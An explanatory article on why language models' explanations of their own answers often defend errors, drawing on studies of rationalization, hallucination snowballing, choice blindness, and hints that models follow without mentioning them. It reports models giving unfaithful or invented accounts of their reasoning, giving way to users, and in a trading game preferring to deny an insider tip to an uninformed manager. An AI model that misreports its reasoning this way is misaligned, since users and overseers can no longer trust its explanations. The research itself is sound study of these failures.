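# Why language models' explanations of their own answers tend to defend errors rather than expose them

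## What it takes for an explanation to reveal an error

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people use them to answer questions, solve problems and write code. Users often ask the model to explain, justify or recheck an answer. They hope this will expose any mistake, so that the model can correct it or the reader can stop relying on the answer. Quite often the model instead argues fluently for the wrong answer, and at other times it withdraws a right answer just as fluently.

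The hope that explaining an answer will reveal its errors has good human precedents. In rubber duck debugging, programmers explain their code line by line to a rubber duck or some other silent listener, and often find the bug while doing so. The Psychologist reported that a meta-analysis by Kiran Bisra's team at Simon Fraser University found an average learning gain of 0.55 standard deviations among students prompted to explain material to themselves. The kind of prompt seems to matter. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists average effects from the same meta-analysis of 0.42 for prompts to justify, 0.68 for prompts to explain and 0.87 for prompts to conceptualize, although each figure comes from different studies and the prompts may not account for the whole gap.

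A programmer explaining code can compare what each line should do with what it does, and a student explaining a lesson can check the explanation against the textbook. A language model that reviews its own answer may have no separate source to check it against.

### How a model comes to explain its own answer

Models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the procedure in *Speech and Language Processing*. The model computes a probability for every possible next token given all the tokens before it, written P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁). The system draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. If the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely first token, and once it is in the text, "Darwin" becomes the most probable next one.

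A language model's explanation depends on the answer it has already given, just as each token depends on the tokens before it. When a user asks for an explanation, the model predicts one from text that includes both the question and the answer. If sampling had produced a different answer, the model would have based its explanation on that one.

Each message in a chat has a conversational role, a label for where the message came from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, lists the roles as system, developer, user, assistant and tool, and reserves "assistant" for the model's own output. But the application sets the label, and developers can submit assistant messages that the model never wrote. In the model's input, its "own earlier answer" is therefore any text labelled "assistant". Researchers use this to plant mistakes in assistant messages.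 These are called injected errors, as opposed to natural errors, which the model made itself.

The reasoning a model writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought. OpenAI hides this reasoning from users of some of its models, except perhaps in summary. An explanation written after the answer is called post-hoc. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that the explanations chatbots usually offer describe why an answer is correct, not necessarily why the model gave it.

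An explanation is faithful if its stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) break faithfulness down into conditions. Changing a stated step should change the answer. The answer should depend on the stated reasoning rather than on something else, such as a hint in the prompt, and the explanation should leave out no critical factor. They also ask that the steps follow the rules of correct reasoning, which they call soundness, but they don't apply this condition strictly because a model can itself reason incorrectly. That allowance matters for finding errors, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer would contain whatever went wrong.

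Rationalization, by contrast, is an explanation fitted to an answer already fixed, and it would be about as convincing if the answer were wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studies the purest form, in which a model is given a question and a settled response and has to write reasoning that connects them. A model can rationalize a right answer as well as a wrong one, and it can do so even when it writes the reasoning before the answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes chains of thought that help compute the answer from those a model writes when it has, in effect, already settled on one.

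Models' explanations do carry information about how the models behave. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes an experiment in which other models tried to predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanations. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected roughly a third of the predictions that had been wrong. But a reader could use an explanation to predict a model's wrong answers without learning that the answers are wrong.

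Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, use "intrinsic self-correction" for a model's revision of its own answer without information from outside the model. External feedback is information the model did not generate, such as a test result, a tool's output, a retrieved document or another judge's verdict. Even a bare signal that the answer is wrong counts, because the model would otherwise have to work that out itself.

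### Four responses to one wrong step

In a simple word problem, a school buys 5 boxes of 16 pencils and hands out 20, and a model is asked how many remain. Its solution contains the step 5 × 16 = 96, then subtracts 20 to get 76. The product should be 80 and the answer 60. A user then asks the model to explain its answer.

A model asked to explain its answer of 76 pencils may defend the error, writing that five boxes of 16 make 96 pencils and that handing out 20 leaves 76. Or it may compute 80 this time and give 60 as the answer, without mentioning the earlier 96 or 76. The new answer is correct, but a reader who has already copied 76 into an inventory gets no warning that it was wrong.

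The model may also identify the error and correct it, writing that the earlier product of 96 was wrong, that 5 × 16 is 80, and that the answer changes to 60. This is the only reply that reveals the mistake. Finally, the model may retract something that was right. It might apologize, call the subtraction a mistake and give 96 as the answer, or it might abandon an entirely correct solution.

A model that silently recomputes the wrong step and one that openly rejects it both answer 60, so scoring only final answers does not distinguish them. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) scored the two behaviors separately in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, the source of the 5 × 16 = 96 step. They injected wrong arithmetic into the reasoning of two open-weight models and asked each model to audit its reasoning and explicitly identify any wrong intermediate result. A fixed judge model then decided whether the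 reply had done so. Over 30 problems, Qwen2.5-72B reached the right final answer 76.7% of the time but named the error only 16.7% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B reached the right answer 70.0% of the time and never named the error. Chen and colleagues had selected problems on which the models had already let the error pass once, so the figures do not show how common the pattern is in ordinary use. In a small follow-up, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, named the error in every trial, so the pattern is not universal.

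Silent correction can also happen within a single explanation. Barez and colleagues describe a solution that gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 when it should be 13. A few lines later, the solution adds 13 to the other two sides without comment. A reader who followed the written steps would not arrive at the model's answer.

On retraction, Huang and colleagues print several replies from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to the instruction to review its previous answer and find problems with it. One question concerned the cost of eating two yogurts a day for 30 days, at four yogurts for $5.00. The model first gave the correct answer, $75. In its review, it said it had made a mistake, multiplied the daily cost of $2.50 by the 15 packs needed instead of by the 30 days, and changed its answer to $37.50. On a question about sheep, it apologized for a mistake and then gave the same correct answer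 as before, 260. On a question about gift bags, its first answer, $18, was wrong, and it corrected this to $24 but misidentified the error. Its first solution had allowed twice for guests who would not turn up, but in its review it blamed the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest, which came from the question itself.

All three reviews admitted a mistake, but only one of the three answers contained one. The instruction to "find problems" presumably contributed to the false admissions, because it implies that problems exist.

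Defending the wrong answer 96 and abandoning the right answer $75 both show poor discrimination, which is how well a judgment separates right answers from wrong ones, as distinct from how often it favours revision. A remedy for one fault can easily aggravate the other. A prompt that makes a model revise more often may raise its correction rate (the share of wrong answers that a re-check turns into right ones), but it may also raise its damage rate (the share of right answers that a re-check turns into wrong ones).

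### When an explanation counts as evidence

An explanation is evidence for an answer only if it would have looked different had the answer been wrong. The likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. It is the share of right answers that come with a convincing explanation divided by the share of wrong answers that do. Multiplying the prior odds that the answer is right by this ratio gives the odds after hearing a convincing explanation.

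A convincing explanation can be weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a user thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and convincing explanations accompany 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 such answers, 700 are right, and 665 of these have a convincing explanation. The other 300 are wrong, and 255 of these have one too. So 665 of the 920 answers with convincing explanations are right, or about 72%, which means a convincing explanation should raise the user's confidence by only about two percentage points.

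An unconvincing explanation would have moved the belief much further, from 70% down to 44%, because only 80 of the 1,000 answers come with one and 35 of those are right. The table varies how often wrong answers come with a convincing explanation, while keeping the 70% starting belief and the 95% rate for right answers.

| Wrong answers with a convincing explanation | Likelihood ratio | Chance the answer is right after a convincing explanation | Chance after an unconvincing one |
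|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.00 | 70% | 70% |
| 85% | 1.12 | 72% | 44% |
| 50% | 1.90 | 82% | 19% |
| 20% | 4.75 | 92% | 13% |

It is plausible that a language model would justify 85% of wrong answers. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) reports a test in which three older language models explained the actions of decision-making software, each in 20 cases where the action was demonstrably wrong. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action fluently in 16 cases, and a Gemini model did so in 19, for a total of 51 out of 60, or 85%. The sample is too small to rank the models, and because all the actions were wrong, the test doesn't show how often the models would justify correct ones. The result does suggest that a model can defend a decision it didn't make, and that a request for a justification may be enough to make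 it do so.

Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT explain why a given answer to a factual question was correct, once for the right answer and once for the wrong one, and showed the explanations to 308 people. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the quality of the justification at 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so perceived quality was almost useless for telling which answer was right. Participants agreed with 78.2% of the right answers and 82.8% of the wrong ones. Agreement was higher for wrong answers partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong, and participants favoured the wrong answers even without explanations. But explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers.

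A later experiment on people taking advice from an AI system supports the same conclusion. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations increased acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce.

An explanation's usefulness also depends on what the reader pays attention to. In the study by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the 12 for right answers did, so a self-contradiction was evidence of an error. In one case, the model answered "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million out of 430 million, or about half. Participants made some use of such contradictions, but they still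 agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had inconsistent explanations, compared with 83.3% of those that had consistent ones.

The pencil problem works the same way. If the defence includes the step 5 × 16 = 96, a reader who checks the multiplication can reject it, but one who judges the defence by its fluency learns almost nothing. If the defence states only that 76 pencils remain after the school hands out 20, even the careful reader has to solve the problem from the start.

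Admissions of error have to pass the same test as defences. GPT-3.5's apologies over the yogurts and the sheep fail it because the answers it apologised for were right. A more articulate admission is not necessarily better evidence of sound judgment. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a study in which six frontier models guessed which answer a teenager had written and, after learning the truth, explained their mistakes. The models blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of 603 explanations. DeepSeek V4 diagnosed itself most readily. It used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, mostly about its own reasoning in the passages the researchers read. In separate sessions, it had the lowest accuracy of the six models and the highest stated confidence.

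## How an answer already given shapes the explanation that follows

Suppose the model in the pencil problem has answered 76 and the user asks why. Since each token depends on all the text before it, including the 76, the probability of an explanation made up of the tokens e₁, e₂ and so on is a product:

P(explanation | question, 76) = P(e₁ | question, 76) × P(e₂ | question, 76, e₁) × …

A user deciding whether to rely on the answer needs P(76 is correct | question), which no term in the product estimates. A smooth justification of either 76 or 60 can be highly probable once that answer is given, although only one of the answers is right. A model can estimate, accurately or not, the chance that 76 is correct if the user asks for it, but a request for reasons doesn't call for that estimate.

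The stated answer can even make a false step likely that the model would otherwise almost never write. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a step once the answer is known:

P(step | question, answer) = P(step | question) × P(answer | question, step) / P(answer | question)

In an invented example, a model solving the pencil problem from scratch writes 5 × 16 = 80 in 99% of attempts and 5 × 16 = 96 in the other 1%. After writing 96 it answers 76 in 95% of cases, and after writing 80 it answers 76 once in a thousand. When 76 is already on the page, the probability of the false product is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.00099), or about 91%. The model's arithmetic is as good as before, but the false product is now likely because 96 usually leads to 76 and 80 almost never does.

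Real models don't follow this rule exactly, because they learn to write explanations from examples and later training, not by working backwards through their own solutions. They have also learned from texts in which people stop and correct themselves, so there is always some chance that a model will openly correct its answer.

Models can write something in favour of most answers. *EVADE* (2025) had several models write explanations for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models produced explanations for all or almost all of the labels. Human annotators also disagree about some of these items, but to a lesser extent.

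Explanations of wrong answers differ somewhat from explanations of right ones. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) compared the words in models' explanations with the words that a simple, transparent classifier uses as evidence. Explanations of wrong predictions mentioned more words that the classifier associated with competing answers. So an explanation can contain evidence against the answer it defends, which a reader who knows what to look for can find.

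The stated source of the earlier answer matters as well as its content. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model's bias towards an answer shown to it largely disappeared when the researchers attributed that answer to another model.

### False claims in support of a wrong answer

*Thinking Out of Order* (2026) points out that ordinary language models that must answer first have to commit to an answer before they have written any reasoning. On easy questions, this does little harm to accuracy. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), Qwen3-8B checked simple factual claims with 89.5% accuracy when it gave its verdict first and 88.0% when it gave its justification first. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 69.7% and 72.5%.

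In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) used harder questions, with yes-or-no answers that take several steps of reasoning to work out. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, does a limited amount of computation before producing each token. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that isn't enough to test whether a sufficiently large number is prime, so a model that begins its reply with "yes" or "no" will sometimes have to guess.

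The researchers wrote three sets of 500 questions. In the first, they asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and it always was. In the second, they listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible. In the third, they asked whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. To support a wrong answer, a model would therefore need a specific falsehood, such as a false claim about a factorization, a flight or a senator's education.

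ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) began 98.4% of its replies with "yes" or "no", and GPT-4 began 95.7% of its replies that way. Whenever either model was wrong, it went on to justify the answer. For example, GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 is not prime and gave the factorization 13 × 745, which equals 9,685. The researchers then asked the same model about each explanation's false claim in a new session. There, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9,677.

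| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims it later rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims it later rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Prime numbers | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 68.6% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Average | 60.1% | 67.4% | 83.4% | 87.0% |

(The paper also gives ChatGPT's senator result as 98 of 153 claims, which would be 64%.)

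Zhang and colleagues call this pattern hallucination snowballing. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and it snowballs when the model commits to an early mistake and then makes further mistakes that it would otherwise have avoided. Their results rule out simple ignorance as the cause of most of the false claims. The results are less conclusive about the actual cause, because the new session both removed the earlier answer and replaced a hard question with an easier one about a single division or flight.

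The right answer to the follow-up questions about false claims was also "no". For the prime numbers, a tendency to say "no" could have produced both the original error and the later rejection. That tendency can't explain the results for the flights and the senators, where the models had first said "yes". Each senator test also checked a second claim, which could be true. In one case, GPT-4 confirmed that John P. Hale had represented New Hampshire but rejected its own earlier claim that he had attended the University of Pennsylvania, so it was distinguishing a true claim from a false one.

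Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions, so that the models reasoned before answering, cut wrong answers to 9.4% for ChatGPT and 3.9% for GPT-4. In 55 of GPT-4's 58 wrong answers to the 1,500 questions, it could reject its false claim when asked separately. An early mistake in the reasoning had much the same effect as an early answer. In one solution, ChatGPT counted three flights out of a city that had only two, then considered the flight that didn't exist. Making the models' word choice more random barely changed the error rates.

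Chatbots have changed since 2023, but later work still finds early mistakes leading to more. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied long factual answers from open-weight models. In the smallest Qwen3 model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the version with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. A mistake therefore raised the risk of the next one by more in the larger model, even though that model made fewer unsupported claims overall. Of the claims that came after a supported one, 29% were unsupported in the larger model, compared with 74% in the smallest.

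This clustering may arise partly because a model knows little about the subject of a particular answer. But the pattern held when Chakrabarti looked only at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. In another experiment, Chakrabarti used a stronger model as a reference to adjust the weaker model's token probabilities, but only between an unsupported claim and the next claim. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims, depending on the model. Chakrabarti did not ask the models about their false claims separately, so the study can't show how many the models would have rejected.

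Even within a chain of thought, a tentative belief can shape the reasoning that follows, much as a stated answer would. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a case in which gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model, was unsure when an AI society had honoured a researcher. It suggested "maybe in 2005", then made up details to support that date and grew increasingly confident.

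*TuringSpace* (2026) examined 293 failed attempts at interactive visual puzzles by three recent open-weight models (Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B). Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the models' reasoning, and one of the researchers agreed with 92% of the labels in a sample of 50. In 68% of the attempts, the wrong belief behind the failure appeared within the first two steps. The models questioned that belief at least once in 89.4% of attempts but gave it up in only 7.5%. In 58 attempts the model worked out the correct solution, but in 36 of those it went back to its original belief. On one puzzle about a falling block, a model calculated where the block would land, stated that as its conclusion, and then submitted the cell it had picked at the start.

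These percentages show that expressing doubt is a poor sign that a model will change its mind. The researchers looked only at failures, so the percentages don't measure how often the models abandon a wrong belief in general.

The falsehood can also come from the user. *MM-Snowball* (2026) tests models on conversations about images in which a question assumes something the image doesn't support, and later questions refer back to it as "it" or "they". A model that accepts the assumption may be deferring to the user as much as staying consistent with its own replies.

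### Choice blindness in people and models

People also defend choices they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph, then asked for the reasons behind the choice. Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 trials (13%), and in no more than 26% even counting those who mentioned it later.

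Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in detail, emotion or confidence. Some participants cited features that only the substituted face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. The researchers named the effect choice blindness. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports that other experiments have since found similar results with sounds, textures, tastes and smells.

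In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with the kind of judgment that AI companies collect to train chatbots. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot responses, and on some trials the next page showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They noticed 18 of 200 swaps (9%), but when they missed one, they did not always make up reasons for the substituted response. Only 42 of their justifications (21%) clearly drew on it, while 69 (34.5%) still matched the response they had preferred. Most of the rest were too vague to assign to either.

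Wu then tested 15 language models on 200 pairs of responses. Each model picked the better response and gave its reasons. Wu next told the model it had chosen the other response, in words such as "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked what made that response stronger. Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false attribution in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of trials. Models were more likely to accept it when their original choice disagreed with the human label for the pair, which Wu treats as a sign that the preference was weak.

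In one trial, DeepSeek-V3 preferred response B and criticised response A as vague and repetitive. When it was then told that it had preferred A, it praised A as focused and clear and said that B introduced a confusing tangent. This was unusual for DeepSeek-V3, which caught 99 of 100 false attributions in a pilot run.

Most of the models did much better than the human participants, but their task was easier because their first reply was still in the text they were given. In a second version of the experiment, Wu shortened that reply to the choice alone, without the reasons. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 models, with the largest increase in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. It fell in one model, and six models nearly always objected in both versions.

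Wu's interpretation is that some models detect the swap by shallow matching against their earlier text. But DeepSeek-R1 could still see which letter it had chosen, so it had the information it needed. A single letter may have little influence compared with a user's confident statement, whereas a paragraph criticising response A makes praise of response A an unlikely continuation. If so, the earlier reasons protected the model because later text tends to agree with earlier text, which is also why a wrong answer misleads it.

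If Wu had deleted the first reply entirely, a model's only evidence of what it had chosen would have been the user's claim, and believing the user would have been reasonable. People in the same position can at least consult their memory, and the title of *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* suggests that forgetting doesn't fully explain their mistakes.

The models firmly corrected false accounts of their choices, but they gave way far more easily when the user mildly disagreed with the choice itself. When the user described the choice correctly but called the other response much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median acceptance rate across 13 models was 91.4%. Some of those reversals may have been reasonable, since people often disagree about which of two chatbot responses is better.

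### Reasons for a choice that did not exist

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, set up a game that, unlike the choice-blindness experiments, had no original choice for an explanation to get wrong. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, were given ten numbered options and told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The experimenter's software, rather than the model, wrote the "DONE", so the text up to that point was exactly the same in every run.

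A model's internal state at any point depends only on its fixed parameters and the text so far. If the text is the same in every run, the state is also the same, so it can't hold a hidden choice of 3 in one run and 8 in another. When the software prompted the model to reveal which option it had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten options.

The models could report a secret choice when the prompt stated one. When told that the choice was option 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. In another version, Shkolnikov let random sampling pick an option and left it in the text. The model later preferred that option in about 99% of cases, and its explanations matched it too. Suppose sampling produced 3 in one run and 7 in another. If asked why it had made its choice, the model would explain choosing 3 in the first run and 7 in the second, even though the runs were identical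 until the option was sampled.

The explanations had to start with "I chose index N because", and the score depended only on N, so it measured which choice the models explained, not how plausible their reasons were. In a control condition, the prompt supplied both a secret choice and a reason for it, which was that the option was even-numbered. The models repeated that reason, so they could report one that was already in the text.

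Shkolnikov's experiment shows that a model can give reasons for an earlier decision it never made. The model would have had a general tendency to favour some numbers over others before sampling, and its explanation might happen to describe that tendency correctly. But the explanation could not be a memory of choosing 3 over 7.

The same can happen with an ordinary question when the answer depends heavily on chance. If a model assigns a probability of 70% to the answer 60 and 30% to 76, two users can get different answers from the same internal state, each with its own justification. If almost all the probability is on one answer, the model's computation largely determined that answer before it appeared, so an explanation could report real causes, though it may not.

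A false account of a secret choice is not enough to show that the model meant to deceive anyone. A person who falsely claimed to have had the number 3 in mind all along might well be lying, but a model can produce the same claim just by continuing the text, without having a hidden number to conceal or intending to mislead the user.

In a separate experiment, Shkolnikov found that whether an answer could mislead its reader did influence the two models from the guessing game, so that game does not show that models never favour misleading answers. The models played a trading system that had acted on an insider tip, and Shkolnikov measured how strongly they preferred to deny having received it. The preference was stronger when the manager asking didn't already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, although the size of the effect varied greatly with the wording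 of the question. The experiments could not determine whether any aim to deceive was the model's own or came from its prompt or training.

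## When the stated reasons are not what produced the answer

An explanation can reveal a faulty step only if it describes the process in which the fault occurred. Suppose the model in the pencil problem answers 76 because the user mentioned that number earlier in the chat. Its explanation may include a multiplication error that a careful reader can catch. But if the explanation leaves out the user's remark, correcting the multiplication won't stop another stray remark from influencing a later answer. If the question is whether a contract clause is enforceable, the explanation may not contain a comparable error for the reader to catch.

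Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found a real error with a hidden cause in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. The model had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. The call randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts, usually after tracing each operation correctly. A reader could see that the range doesn't follow from the steps, but nothing in the response explains why Gemma got it wrong.

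The names of the two parameters caused the mistake. When the researchers changed max and min to a and b, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. With the names upper and lower, it made the mistake about 57% of the time. A comment explaining what max and min actually did hardly helped, and Gemma still got the range wrong about 73% of the time.

### Testing an explanation by intervention

Researchers usually can't observe directly why a model gave an answer. Instead they change the suspected cause, leave the rest of the prompt alone and see whether the answer moves. The effect of the cause is the difference between two probabilities:

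effect = P(answer | cause present) − P(answer | cause absent)

For Gemma's parameter names, the effect is 26/30 − 1/30, or 83 percentage points. An explanation that leaves out a cause with a large effect is unfaithful. Researchers can also test the reason the model gave by changing the case so that the reason no longer holds. If the answer stays the same, the reason probably had little effect on it, although a model with several good reasons might keep its answer after losing one.

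In a related test, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut off models' chains of thought after each sentence and asked for an answer at that point. If the answer stops changing before the chain ends, the model had probably reached it before writing the remaining sentences. The paper warns that such reasoning can still be faithful, since a model may reach an answer early for the same reasons it then writes down.

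*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought when they held a strong belief about the question. Unfaithful reasoning was more likely when the belief was weak. An unchanged answer is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that the written reasons are false.

### Hints that models follow but don't mention

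Researchers can also add a hint to the prompt, typically a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation would have to mention it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues worded prompts in ways that biased models' answers, and the models' explanations did not reveal the source of the bias.

Reasoning models write at length before they answer, which gives them more room to mention a hint. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models exam questions with misleading hints and examined the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. The hint was missing from the answer in more than half of these cases, and from both the answer and the chain of thought in 11.8%. The hint may not have influenced some of these choices, because a model can pick the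 same wrong option without it.

Where the models acknowledged a hint depended on the kind of hint. When they followed a professor's opinion, they acknowledged it in both the chain of thought and the answer in 58.8% of cases. Hints that Young classes as unethical were acknowledged in the chain of thought but not in the answer in 62.7% of the cases where the models followed them. The models also differed widely, with the chain of thought and the answer diverging in 94.7% of cases for Step-3.5-Flash but only 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

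*Lie to Me* (2026) reports a similarly wide gap in GPT-OSS-120B, which acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. These figures are approximate because they come from keyword matching. The same study scored overall faithfulness at 69.7% with a Claude Sonnet model as judge and at 82.6% with an automated pipeline that used text patterns and another model. A percentage for how often models admit to using hints therefore means little without the scoring rule.

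A model may also conceal a reason that appears in its thinking. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted invented reasons into models' thinking, such as a note to avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had adopted his name. These reasons shaped the models' answers, but the models did not disclose that influence.

Most hint experiments only give the model an opportunity to mention the hint. Karvonen and colleagues also asked directly, "why did you answer X?" They used two kinds of hint: a user's opinion on whether someone in a personal dispute had behaved badly, and a cue attached to an exam question. By sampling answers with and without each hint, they found 150 cases per model where the hint had changed the answer and 150 where it had made little or no difference. The answer agreed with the hint in every case. The table shows how often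 each model's explanations attributed the answer to the hint. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 read the same conversations and explained the larger Qwen model's answers.

| Who explained the answer | Opinion had changed it | Opinion had not | Exam cue had changed it | Exam cue had not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, as an outside reader | 100% | 100% | 91% | 36% |

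Qwen3.5-397B's explanations attributed the answer to an exam cue about 13 times as often when the cue had affected the answer as when it hadn't, so these attributions were informative. But the explanations left the cue out in 62% of the cases where it had mattered. Claude Opus 4.8's explanations attributed the answer to the user's opinion every time, so they gave no information about whether the opinion had made a difference.

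Asking a yes-or-no question didn't solve the problem. When Karvonen and colleagues asked whether removing the hint would change the answer, Qwen3-8B answered yes almost every time, whether or not that was true, and Qwen3.5-397B nearly always answered no. The smaller model reported being influenced far more often but was no better at identifying which hints had influenced it.

### Arguing for the same answer to opposite questions

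Planted hints are artificial, and a model's explanations might be more honest on ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used no hints. They asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate conversations. They removed ambiguous pairs, leaving 4,834 in which the correct answer to exactly one question was "yes".

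One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" when asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. The same reasoning should have led to "yes" when the researchers asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, but the model argued that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents and answered "no" again. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered "no" 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

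The first explanation contains no mistake, so a reader who saw only that one would have no reason to doubt it. A reader can see the problem only by comparing the two explanations, because the model did not apply its stated rule when that rule supported the other answer.

A few contradictory answers could be chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to the whole group of similar questions had to favour "yes" or "no" by at least five points. The correct answer to the question it did worse on also had to be the opposite of the favoured answer. This pattern suggests that a general preference for one word produces the answers, even though each explanation is about rivers or release dates.

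GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs among the 15 models in the main comparison, at 13.49%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it was allowed a short period of reasoning. With a much larger reasoning allowance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet became slightly less faithful, partly because it made up reasons for answering yes or no to questions it had previously declined to answer. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

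Some of these contradictions may come from faulty recall. Reordering a question may change which facts the model recalls, and an explanation that cites a wrongly recalled date could faithfully describe how the model went wrong. In about half of the unfaithful pairs in a typical model, the explanations cited inconsistent facts without switching arguments, which fits faulty recall. But in another 18%, the model kept its facts and changed its argument, as Gemini did with the salt flat. The researchers could also partly predict the lean from the model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning, though they regard the direction of cause and effect as unproven.

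Arcuschin and colleagues also looked at correct answers to problems from the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. One problem is to find all positive whole numbers n for which there are positive whole numbers a, b and c such that 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed, then wrote that it had examined the constraints carefully and concluded that only n = 1 works. That answer is correct, but one failed attempt does not rule out the other cases. When the researchers showed the same model this step in a new chat, it labeled the deduction invalid.

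A reader can find the gap in the Putnam solution by checking its written steps, but can't find the fault in Gemini's first answer about the river by checking that answer alone. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore recommend using a chain of thought to discount bad answers rather than to certify good ones. A bad step is a reason to doubt the answer, but even steps with no visible errors may have had little to do with how the model reached it.

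### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Some researchers try to look at the computation itself. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One part of the network estimates the rough size of the sum, while another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

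Anthropic suggests this happens because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own internal method for doing sums. If so, the model may have no access to that method, or at least no practice in describing it, so it need not be hiding anything.

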